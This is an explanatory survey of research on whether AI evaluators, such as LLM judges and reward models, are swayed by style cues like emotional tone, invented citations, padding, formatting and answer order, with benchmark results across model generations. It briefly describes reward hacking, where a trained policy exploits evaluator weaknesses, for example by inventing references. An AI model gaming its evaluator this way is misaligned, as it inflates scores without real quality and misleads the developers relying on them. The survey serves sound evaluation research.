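# Will far more capable AI evaluators judge substance over style?

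## What does it mean for an AI evaluator to judge substance over style?

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores or compares outputs, usually text written by another AI model. Developers use evaluators in place of large numbers of human readers to rank models on benchmarks, label data and provide the signal that new models learn from. An evaluator judges substance over style when its verdict depends on what matters for the task, such as whether an answer is correct and complete, and stays the same when only the presentation changes.

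### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Many evaluators are LLM judges, which are large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) prompted to give a verdict in text. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) describes an LLM judge as needing a task to follow, one or more responses to evaluate and a grading scheme. The judge can choose between two responses (pairwise) or give a single response a number (pointwise). A reasoning judge is an LLM judge that writes out a chain of reasoning before its verdict. The difference is partly one of degree, since many prompts ask an ordinary LLM judge for a short explanation first.

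A preference model, also called a reward model, writes nothing. It gives each response a numerical score, and its developers train it on pairs of responses in which somebody has marked the preferred one. The marks usually come from human annotators, from a carefully prompted language model or from both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, the preference model is a 72-billion-parameter language model with a single number as its output, and the pairs record human choices. The usual training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

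P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include the reasons for those choices. If annotators tended to pick the longer response, scoring longer responses higher improves the fit, whether or not the extra length helped them.

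In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the policy, which is the model that learns from the scores, writes several responses to one prompt, and the evaluator scores each of them. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable. If four responses score 4, 6, 6 and 8, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. The adjusted scores are therefore about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, and the update moves the policy towards the response that scored 8. If that response differs from the two that scored 6 only by an invented reference, the policy learns to invent references.

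When an AI evaluator gives the verdicts in such a loop, researchers call them AI feedback. Liu and colleagues say that human and AI feedback are still the main way to train models when nobody can check the quality of an output directly, which is the case for most essays and advice.

### Where the line between style and substance falls

One question in CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), a benchmark for LLM judges, asks for the dot product of the vectors (−3, 5) and (−2, 1). Answer A names the method, multiplies the matching elements to get 6 and 5, and adds them to get 11. Answer B reaches 11 by the same steps but refers loosely to top numbers and bottom numbers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, treats A as the better answer. If B also included an invented textbook reference with a page number, its arithmetic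 would be no more correct and its explanation no clearer, so an evaluator that chose A should still choose A.

The reference is a style cue, meaning a feature such as length, formatting, tone or a citation that should not change the verdict on the task at hand. Substance is what the verdict should depend on. In this pair it includes clarity, so substance can depend on how a response is worded as well as on what it says.

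The line between substance and style also depends on the task. For proposals of scientific ideas, *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts the research problem, the mechanism, the relations between variables and the verifiable contributions as substance, and verbosity, rhetorical strength, confidence and claims of novelty as style. That division is sensible for deciding which experiment to fund, but it would be a poor one for judging a message to a friend in trouble, where a warm tone is part of what the message should provide. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and language models as raters of supportive messages. The raters judged, among other things, whether a response expressed warmth or compassion and how far it would make the other person feel validated.

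Even in emotional support, a kind message can encourage a bad judgement, so an evaluator has to weigh its kindness separately from what it encourages. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found that a friend-like persona made a model's emotional support more soothing but also made the model endorse the user's reading of events more often. A majority vote of lay raters identified only 60% of the endorsements that experts had confirmed.

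### The perturbation test

Two responses taken from real use nearly always differ in both substance and style, so a preference between them does not show whether substance or style decided it. A perturbation test separates the two by adding or changing a style cue while keeping the substance fixed, then checking whether the verdict changes.

In CALM, which Ye and colleagues set up in 2024, an LLM judge receives an instruction, a question and two responses, one of which the researchers consider better, and returns a verdict. The researchers then alter one response or the instruction and ask again. A language model writes the alterations that depend on a response's content, such as padding, an emotional tone or a made-up citation. The other alterations come from fixed templates.

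CALM covers twelve biases, but only some of them concern style in the sense used above. Length, tone and citations are features of the response itself, while the order of the responses, a claim that 90% of people prefer one of them, and the name of a famous model as its author are part of the surrounding prompt. In the "fallacy oversight" test, unlike the others, a sound judge should change its verdict, because the alteration wrecks the better response's reasoning while leaving its conclusion intact.

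In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff reused and tightened nine of CALM's twelve tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They tested seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which are evaluators that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They shuffled the order of the responses because CALM's released data always showed the better one first, so a judge that favored the first position would have looked accurate. They also generated new citations because most of the released ones belonged to other questions. CALM includes notes that assign an assistant an identity such as "refugee", and they added a neutral one, "software engineer", to measure how much adding any note changes the judgments.

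For questions with a definite answer, CALM pairs two correct and complete responses, one less clear and coherent than the other. Rewriting the better response in an angry or tearful tone may well make it less clear too, in which case the test has changed its substance as well as its tone. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they did not have people check the rewrites. The judge is also told to disregard the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants, but is not told to disregard tone or citations. Penalising an invented citation could even be good judgement, and only a test with real citations would settle that.

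### Robustness, consistency and excess

Ye and colleagues measure two things. The robustness rate, RR, is the share of altered prompts on which the verdict matches the one given on the original prompt. The consistency rate, CR, is the share on which the verdict matches when the judge simply receives the original prompt a second time. CR is needed because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a verdict can change with no cue at all. Lukassen and colleagues combine the two rates into the excess, the share of verdicts that the cue changes beyond those that repetition changes:

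RR = (altered prompts with an unchanged verdict) / (all altered prompts)

CR = (repeated prompts with an unchanged verdict) / (all repeated prompts)

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

Suppose an evaluator judges 100 pairs of answers. Adding a citation changes 12 of its verdicts, and sending the original prompts again changes 4, so RR = 0.88, CR = 0.96 and E = 0.08. A second evaluator might also have an RR of 0.88 but change 12 verdicts when the original prompts are sent again, so its E is 0. RR alone would not distinguish it from the first evaluator, even though the citation has no measurable effect on it and its fault is that it is erratic.

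An excess of 0.08 is above 0.05, the margin Lukassen and colleagues chose as the smallest effect worth calling a bias, though they grant that any such margin is a judgement call. But their rule requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 0.05, and with 100 pairs it would not. If the 4 pairs that changed on repetition are among the 12 that changed with the citation, a rough calculation puts the interval at 0.03 to 0.13. If they are 4 other pairs, the interval runs from about zero to 0.16. At the same rates, between 300 and 700 pairs would be enough to call the effect a bias.

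The excess E also understates the cue's effect because chance sometimes reverses a change that the cue caused, making the verdict look unaffected. Suppose the cue alone changes a share q of the verdicts and chance independently changes a share r = 1 − CR. Lukassen and colleagues show that E = q(1 − 2r), so if r = 0.04 and E = 0.08, q is about 0.087. The gap between E and q is small for a consistent evaluator and larger for an erratic one. If the two kinds of change are not independent, the size of the gap is unknown, but E still does not overstate q as long as chance changes verdicts on altered prompts as often as on repeated ones.

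A cue can change an evaluator's score or probability without changing its verdict, so counting changed verdicts misses part of the cue's effect. If the score or probability is used as the reward in training, the policy still learns from the change.

### Why a cue must go on both answers

CALM added most of its cues to the worse response. This detects an evaluator that rewards the cue, because the cue pulls it towards the wrong answer. But it misses an evaluator that penalises the cue, and may even make that evaluator look good.

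An evaluator over-corrects when it penalises a response for carrying a style cue even though that response is better. Only a cue on the better response can reveal this. For example, an evaluator might always give the same verdict when a comparison is repeated, pick the better answer in 90 of 100 pairs without references, and reject any answer that carries a reference. Adding references to the worse answers would change ten verdicts and make it right in all 100 pairs, although its rule has nothing to do with the quality of the answers. If the references were on the better answers instead, 90 verdicts would change and it would be wrong every time. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added citations and padding to each response in turn, as CALM had already done with emotional tone.

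Ji and colleagues point out that an evaluator that gives nearly the same score to everything will hardly react to style but will be useless. They therefore also measure how often an evaluator scores a sound idea above a hollow or flawed version of it, and how often it scores a strong idea written plainly above a weak one written persuasively. Judging substance over style means passing all of these tests.

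### The question of extrapolation

Some style effects shrank between the LLM judges of 2024 and those of 2026, and others did not. These measurements cover only the models that researchers could test. It is harder to tell what they imply for far more capable evaluators, and in particular whether some style cues would still influence verdicts however capable the evaluator became. That lasting influence is the residual style weight.

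The argument from discernment is that a more capable evaluator can check the substance itself, as an expert can, and so relies less on surface signs. The argument from inheritance is that evaluators learn their sensitivity to those signs from human preferences. Ye and colleagues raise this possibility when they trace biases in LLM judges to the limits of human cognition. If evaluators do learn it this way, greater capability might only reproduce those preferences more faithfully. The argument from exploitation is that a policy as capable as its evaluator will find any remaining weakness and exploit it through reward hacking, raising its score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure.

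## How has style sensitivity changed with model size, generation and reasoning?

One evaluator can be more capable than another because it is newer, is larger or reasons for longer before giving a verdict. Developers tend to change all three at once and often keep model sizes secret, so most comparisons don't separate their effects. The results also differ by cue. The newest LLM judges hardly react to the order of the responses any more, but an emotional tone changes about as many of their verdicts as it did in 2024, or more.

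### The same prompts in 2024 and 2026

Lukassen and colleagues sent the same 15,195 requests to each of seven LLM judges. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, were also judges in CALM's original tests. The other five are 2026 models: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives the excess for each judge, in verdicts per 100. The last row, from the fallacy oversight test, counts the flaws each judge overlooked.

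| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either response | 17 | 30 | 38 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 35 |
| Invented citation on the better response | 7 | 14 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 29 | 26 |
| Invented citation on the worse response | 13 | 12 | 32 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Padding on the better response | 7 | 4 | 19 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 17 |
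| Padding on the worse response | 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped order | 37 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Claimed majority for the worse response | 15 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Strong model named as author of the worse response | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Irrelevant note about one assistant | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Note giving one assistant an identity | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
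| Neutral note ("software engineer") | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Flawed reasoning overlooked | 35 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The 95% intervals are up to ±9 points for the citations and narrower for most other cues, so small differences between neighbouring columns mean little.

The effect of response order fell far more. Swapping the responses changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for the two older judges but at most 6 for the newer ones, and no newer judge meets the paper's rule for a position bias. A claim of majority support and a strong model's name also swayed GPT-3.5 Turbo more than any 2026 judge, but most of that decline had already occurred by GPT-4o.

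CALM's prompt tells judges to disregard order and names, so better instruction-following could explain part of these falls, but it can't be enough on its own. The eight typed decision models in the same study, all recent as of October 2026, received the same instruction and still changed 8 to 24 verdicts per 100 when the order was different. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B. A claimed majority changes 6 of 100 verdicts for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 for these two. Lukassen and colleagues cannot tell whether the fine-tuning, the request format or the missing written explanation brought the sensitivity back. Robustness in a new language model therefore does not automatically carry over to an evaluator built from it.

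The effect of padding changed direction between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2026 judges. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, padding raised the worse response's share of verdicts by 13 percentage points and the better response's share by 9. GPT-4o was close to neutral, with changes of +2 and −4 points respectively. With the 2026 judges, padding lowered the better response's share by 10 to 19 points. It lowered the worse response's share by only 1 to 4 points, but these judges seldom chose the worse response even without padding. Their median accuracy stayed at about 98% when the worse response was padded and fell from 97% to 85% when the better one was padded.

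Citations show a similar reversal, but it happened earlier. Adding an invented citation made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose the worse response 12 points more often and the better response 6 points more often. GPT-4o chose the cited response less often, by 13 points when it was the worse one and 14 when it was the better one. The judges of 2026 chose it 14 to 39 points less often. Their median accuracy was 67% without citations, 89% with a citation on the worse response and 31% with one on the better response. The reaction to citations therefore did not weaken between 2024 and 2026, and when the citation was on the better response, it was roughly twice as strong as GPT-4o's.

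Emotional tone has the largest effect in the table. The table still understates it, because it averages cases where the better response was given a tone with cases where the worse one was, and nearly all the changed verdicts come from the first group. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better response in an emotional tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol's from 94% to 18% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 97% to 42%. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the seven judges, fell the least, from 87% to 71%. The effect also depended on the emotion, as the median 2026 judge kept 56% of its verdicts when the better response became cheerful and 20% when it became angry.

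Some of this may not be sensitivity to tone, since a rewrite can also make the better response less clear. Lukassen and colleagues found that under this test the prompt accounts for 90% of the variation in which verdicts the LLM judges change, so some rewrites change almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. That could mean that particular rewrites damaged the explanation. The data show only that two years of progress did not make judges less responsive to whatever these rewrites alter.

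The average excess over all twelve tests is 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median judge of 2026. By this measure, judges have not improved since GPT-4o. But without the two tests that add a citation or padding to the better response, the average is about 7 for the median 2026 judge and still about 9 for GPT-4o. A benchmark that omitted those tests would have shown modest progress, because it would have missed much of the over-correction.

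### Agreement, order and length across 21 judges

A wider but less controlled comparison comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers, with release dates from April 2024 to March 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgements. One of their benchmarks, JudgeBench, contains 350 items on which one answer is objectively correct. Another, MT-Bench, contains 2,391 comparisons that human experts decided by preference. They measured agreement with these labels by Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

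κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. A judge that matches 80% of the labels when chance would give 50% has a κ of 0.6.

On JudgeBench, κ rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025) and 0.606 for GPT-5.4 (March 2026), so the newer models were better at recognising correct answers. On MT-Bench the same three models scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457, so agreement with human preferences barely changed. Norman and colleagues attribute this to MT-Bench, which compresses differences between strong judges. Its κ values for all 21 models span 13.5 points, compared with 60.4 points on JudgeBench.

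Models that were better at recognizing correct answers did not show less position bias in this series. Norman and colleagues showed every pair of responses in both orders and measured position bias as how far the first response's share of wins was from one half. The bias was 0.045 for GPT-4o, 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. It rose from 0.002 in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.038 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.008 in Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.015 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all the models tested, it ranged from 0.002 to 0.192, and the small Qwen 3 8B had the highest value.

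These numbers seem to conflict with the steep fall that Lukassen and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Sol, but the two studies measure different things. Norman and colleagues measure a judge's net preference for one position, so a judge that favours the first response on some pairs and the second on equally many others can score near zero, even though order decides many of its verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues count every verdict that changes with the order. Norman and colleagues also suppressed the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and several other models to keep the judges comparable, so their results describe newer models without one of their main advances.

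How much the order of the answers affects a verdict depends on how difficult the comparison is for the judge. Norman and colleagues measured this effect for 16 judges, and the median share of verdicts that changed with the order was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on the harder JudgeBench. The share rose from 0.077 to 0.253 for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, but fell by about two fifths for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two strongest judges overall. One would expect this pattern if order mainly settles comparisons that a judge cannot otherwise decide, because a judge that can tell which answer is correct has less need to rely on anything else. The same judge could then be robust to order on easy material but sensitive to it on hard material.

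Norman and colleagues report that the correlation between the difference in length of two responses and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially, because work from 2023 attributed 20–40% of the variance in verdicts to such effects. However, they tested no judge from 2023, and the oldest models they did test already had correlations near zero (0.008 for Mixtral 8x22B and 0.003 for GPT-4o). If the measures are comparable at all, the decline must have come before the period they tested.

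A judge can react strongly to padding even if its verdicts show almost no correlation with length. Responses from real use are longer for good reasons as well as bad ones, so a judge that rewards useful detail and penalises filler may show no overall relation between length and verdict. Lukassen and colleagues' perturbation test isolates the filler, and the newer judges react to it more than GPT-4o did. Norman and colleagues themselves warn against generalising beyond their single prompt.

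### Formatting and the difference between breaking a tie and overriding quality

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote pairs of responses that should tie. In some pairs, the content is the same but one response uses markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold text, while the other is plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain version. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chooses markdown. Averaged over both orders of presentation, the scores were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

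The three judges with the strongest preference all date from spring 2025, and the other two are older, with GPT-4o the oldest and Llama 3.3 next. If the preference declined steadily with each generation, the pattern would be reversed. Five models from four companies are too few to show that the preference is growing, since differences in the companies' training methods may explain the pattern equally well.

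A preference for markdown could be reasonable if markdown makes a text easier to read. Soumik checked this on 30 pairs with two human annotators, who preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time. So a small part of the judges' preference may be reasonable, but the sample is too small to measure that part precisely.

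When one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, the judges disagreed about which to prefer. Llama 3.3 (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the longer response, GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12). When Soumik cut responses short, so that the longer version was more complete, all five chose the longer version at least 88% of the time. The judges could evidently recognise missing content, but they differed in how they treated surplus text.

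In these tests the judge has no difference in quality to go on. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, asked instead how often a cue overrides one. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs in which human annotators preferred one response. For most of its style cues, a language model rewrites both responses, weakening the cue in the better one and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model then discards pairs whose order of quality the rewriting has changed. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong:

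BSR = (verdicts correct before and wrong after) / (verdicts correct before)

On this benchmark, newer and stronger models do much better. Appealing formatting overturned 41.1% of correct verdicts by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22.1% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 17.6% by DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% by OpenAI's o4-mini and 12.2% by Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Instruct. Length overturned 66.0% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts and 11.2% to 30.5% of the other models'. Citations overturned 28.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 3.1% to 10.6% of the others'. Across all twelve cues tested, the rate was 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2% to 12.4% for the other four. Zhou and colleagues still list length, order and formatting as the most persistent problems.

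Soumik's results and these can both be right. A strong preference for markdown decides a comparison between equally good responses, but it will less often outweigh a difference in quality when the judge is better at detecting such differences. Progress may therefore have reduced how often formatting overrides quality without reducing the preference itself. The preference would still affect a policy trained on the judge's verdicts whenever the policy's responses to a prompt are nearly equal in substance.

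The bias sensitivity rate does not subtract changes that occur by chance, which matters a lot for good judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy over all 4,504 pairs fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by about 22 points. The net pull towards the worse response therefore shrank much more than the headline rates suggest. But most of these tests add the cue to the worse response, so they cannot detect a judge penalising the cue. This is why Zhou and colleagues could find that citations and emotional tone rarely mislead newer judges, while Lukassen and colleagues found strong reactions to both.

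JudgeBiasBench also includes preference models, and a newer version of one did better without being larger. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 had a rate of 20.6%, while its successor, also an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, had a rate of 11.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more and cleaner preference data. Formatting still overturned 20.4% of the successor's correct choices.

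### Larger models

A language model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It also compared generations, using four successive releases from the company MiniMax, M2 to M2.7. Its bias tests used LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of responses in which the worse one is superficially appealing.

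The smallest judge was right on 46.3% of these pairs, no better than guessing. Accuracy was 61.7% with 4 billion parameters and 67.8% with 32 billion. Adding a fixed, harmless padding text had an effect of 0.547 on the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 on the MiniMax models. Reversing the order changed 32.0% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models'. The padding and order results compare a small model from one family with models from another, so they show that the stronger judges were less sensitive, but not that size was the reason.

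Across the eight judges, accuracy on LLMBar and the share of verdicts that change with answer order have a correlation of r = −0.957. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests because the two measures are partly linked by definition. A verdict that changes with the order is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a judge that changes a share f of its verdicts can have an average accuracy of at most 1 − f/2 over both orders. This limit does not explain the whole correlation, since the smallest judge could have reached 84% under it but reached only 46.3%. Still, eight models from two families on one benchmark cannot support a forecast. Yang and colleagues call the relation an association and make no claim about its cause.

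The gains from larger and newer models also seem to diminish. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant gains between neighbouring models were from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and on a sample of human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. On PandaLM, another set of human judgements, the 32-billion-parameter judge (76.9%) was no more accurate than the smallest (77.9%). No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before it. The newest, M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed, at least as many as any of its predecessors.

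More expensive models are not consistently less biased than cheaper ones from the same company. In Norman and colleagues' tests, position bias was 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.002 for the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.013 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly differed. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that larger judges were often more easily fooled than smaller ones by answers without any content. Greater size clearly helps a very small judge do the task at all, but there is little evidence that further increases reduce sensitivity to style.

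### Reasoning before the verdict

Some models can judge with or without a chain of reasoning, so the effect of reasoning can be measured with everything else held fixed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models in both modes on RewardBench, a benchmark of better and worse responses. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model by about 10 points and less than doubled the computation. On the benchmark's difficult chat comparisons, that model's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model improved only from 44.5% to 46.6% on the same comparisons, so reasoning added little when the model was too weak to use it.

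The 4-billion-parameter judge was also more consistent with reasoning than without it under every cue. When a language model had padded the worse response, consistency was 83.48% with reasoning and 73.86% without. The corresponding figures were 91.3% and 83.4% when the order of the responses changed, 91.8% and 86.6% when a majority was said to favor one response, and 93.2% and 91.2% when a response came with a note about who had written it.

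Part of this gain could be a general reduction in noise, because Jayarao and colleagues did not subtract the verdicts that change on repetition. Consistency also rose by 4.6 points when the cue was an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter, which gives a rough idea of how much of the gain could be noise reduction. The gains for padding (9.6 points) and order (7.9 points) are larger, which suggests a real reduction in sensitivity, although the padding test used a different selection of pairs.

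Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested larger models in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* and reached the more sceptical conclusion that reasoning models are no more robust to claims about which answer most people favour. They compared DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, with DeepSeek-V3, which does not, and a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B with the original. Telling the judges that most people favoured the wrong answer reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one set of human preferences from 73% to 37%.

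Its own results are somewhat more favourable to reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 lost more accuracy than DeepSeek-R1 on all four preference sets, with average losses of about 33 and 21 points respectively. The reasoning version of Llama lost less than the original on three of the four. Yet GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, lost only 7 points on average. Reasoning seems to reduce this sensitivity within a model family, but differences between families can matter more.

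The results for claims of authority are less favourable. On questions with a definite answer, attaching such a claim to a wrong option lowered accuracy by an average of about 11 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 22 for DeepSeek-V3. But it lowered accuracy by about 20 points for the reasoning version of Llama and 14 for the original. On some of the preference data, adding a claim of authority to the worse response raised accuracy, by 14 points for GPT-4o and 13 for DeepSeek-R1 on one set. Wang and colleagues suggest that a citation may prompt a more thorough check. Later results from Lukassen and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the judges may have penalised the citation.

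Wang and colleagues also reported a new sensitivity, which they named superficial reflection bias. When they inserted a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two responses, DeepSeek's models chose the second response more often. They attribute this to training data in which reasoning text tends to end with the right answer, so whatever follows an apparent pause for thought looks like a considered conclusion. If they are right, the weakness comes from the reasoning itself, which would count against the idea that reasoning removes style effects.

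But the evidence for that reading is weak. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed the same pattern. Even without the phrase, moving the better response from first to second place raised accuracy on one preference set from 39% to 93% for DeepSeek-V3, and only from 60% to 85% for DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues later included the phrase in JudgeBiasBench, where it overturned 11.4% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts and 8.5% of o4-mini's, compared with 13.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 33.7% for the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The phrase affects many kinds of judges, and reasoning judges are not especially vulnerable to it.

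Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning for the low overall rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they do not count as a reasoning model, had an overall rate within about 2 points of all three, and length affected its verdicts less than those of DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. General ability may therefore explain much of what they attribute to reasoning. Lukassen and colleagues' results for judges from 2026 are consistent with this. In their tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned briefly before their verdicts, because their providers do not allow users to turn reasoning off, while the other three judges wrote only a short explanation. An emotional tone changed 38 and 31 verdicts per 100 for the two that reasoned, and 29 to 35 for the others. The reasoning setting was low, so more reasoning might have helped.

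### Trends by cue

In the table, "reversed" means that judges went from rewarding a cue to penalising it, and "unclear" covers both conflicting and missing results.

| Cue | Newer generations | Larger models | Reasoning before the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the responses | Falling: 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 in the older judges, at most 6 in 2026, though net lean did not fall in every family | Unclear: stronger judges change fewer verdicts, but size is mixed with model family | Falling: consistency up from 83% to 91% in one small model |
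| Length and padding | Reversed: GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, the judges of 2026 penalise it | Unclear: effect down from 0.547 to about 0.13, but across families | Falling: consistency up from 74% to 83% in one small model |
| Markdown and appealing formatting | Unclear: it overrides quality less often, but several 2025 judges strongly prefer it between equal responses | Unclear | Unclear |
| Invented citations or claims of authority | Reversed, with a penalty that has grown since GPT-4o | Unclear | Unclear: smaller losses for DeepSeek, larger ones for Llama |
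| Emotional tone | Flat since GPT-4o: 30 verdicts per 100, then 29 to 38 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claimed majority | Falling from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, flat since | Unclear | Falling in most comparisons within a family |
| Name of a strong model as author | Falling: 10 and 6 verdicts per 100, then 1 to 6 | Unclear | Falling slightly in one small model |
| Phrase that imitates reflection | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear: reasoning and non-reasoning judges both react |

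## How far can these measurements be extrapolated?

Extending these trends to far more capable evaluators assumes that a lower bias score means an evaluator recognizes substance better, and that whatever lowered the score will keep lowering it. The evidence gives reasons to doubt both.

### Low bias scores and recognition of substance

A bias score can fall merely because an evaluator has started to penalise a cue that the test puts on the worse answer. Casu and colleagues, who ran nine of CALM's tests on six LLM judges in November 2026, also recorded which way the verdicts moved. Emotional tone and invented citations changed the most verdicts for every judge. On average the judges kept 72% of their verdicts under emotional tone, 71% under invented citations, and at least 82% under each of the other cues. The judges moved away from the altered answer in 97% of the verdicts changed by an emotional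 rewrite and 89% of those changed by an invented citation. The three judges that were diffusion models, which fill in many words of a text at once, showed the same pattern as the three that write word by word.

Some of this may be good judgement. Most of the released CALM citations that Casu and colleagues used were mismatched, and a judge has reason to mark down an answer that cites a book on an unrelated subject. Some of the replacements that Lukassen and colleagues generated are absurd too. In one, Nelson Mandela explains in a 1994 interview that the last step for a young bird is to leave the nest. An answer with such a quotation may deserve a deduction, but that doesn't mean the deduction should outweigh everything else about the answer, as it usually did for the judges of 2026.

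Over-correction also differs from sensitivities that mostly affect close calls, because it can reverse confident verdicts too. The typed decision models in the same study gave probabilities that indicate how sure they were before a cue appeared. In most tests, cues reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. But a citation or an emotional tone on the better response also reversed confident verdicts. An evaluator that could tell answers apart more easily would have fewer close calls, so most cues would affect it less, but this alone would not stop it from over-correcting.

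High accuracy on CALM is not good evidence of recognising substance either. In the pairs behind its tone and padding tests, both answers are correct, and the worse one is often worse only in style. One of these worse answers explains the price of a magazine with "boom, you got the mag price" and ends with "dude". Another describes storks as "situated diametrically across the zoological park". A judge that picks the better answer in 97% of such pairs recognises clear writing, but it could still be unable to find an error in an argument.

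Ji and colleagues measured recognition of substance separately in SciStyleBench, a benchmark from August 2026. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had a language model write 15 versions of each. Some versions change only the presentation, for example by making the idea sound grander or more certain. Others change the substance: a "hollow" version loses its supporting content, a "flawed" one gains a logical weakness and an "enriched" one gains information. The judges score every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity, and three measures summarise the scores:

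SBI (style bias index) = average absolute difference between the scores of a restyled version and a neutral paraphrase

SRR (substance recognition rate) = share of pairs in which the version with stronger substance scores higher

AWR (adversarial win rate) = share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain words scores higher than a weak one in persuasive words

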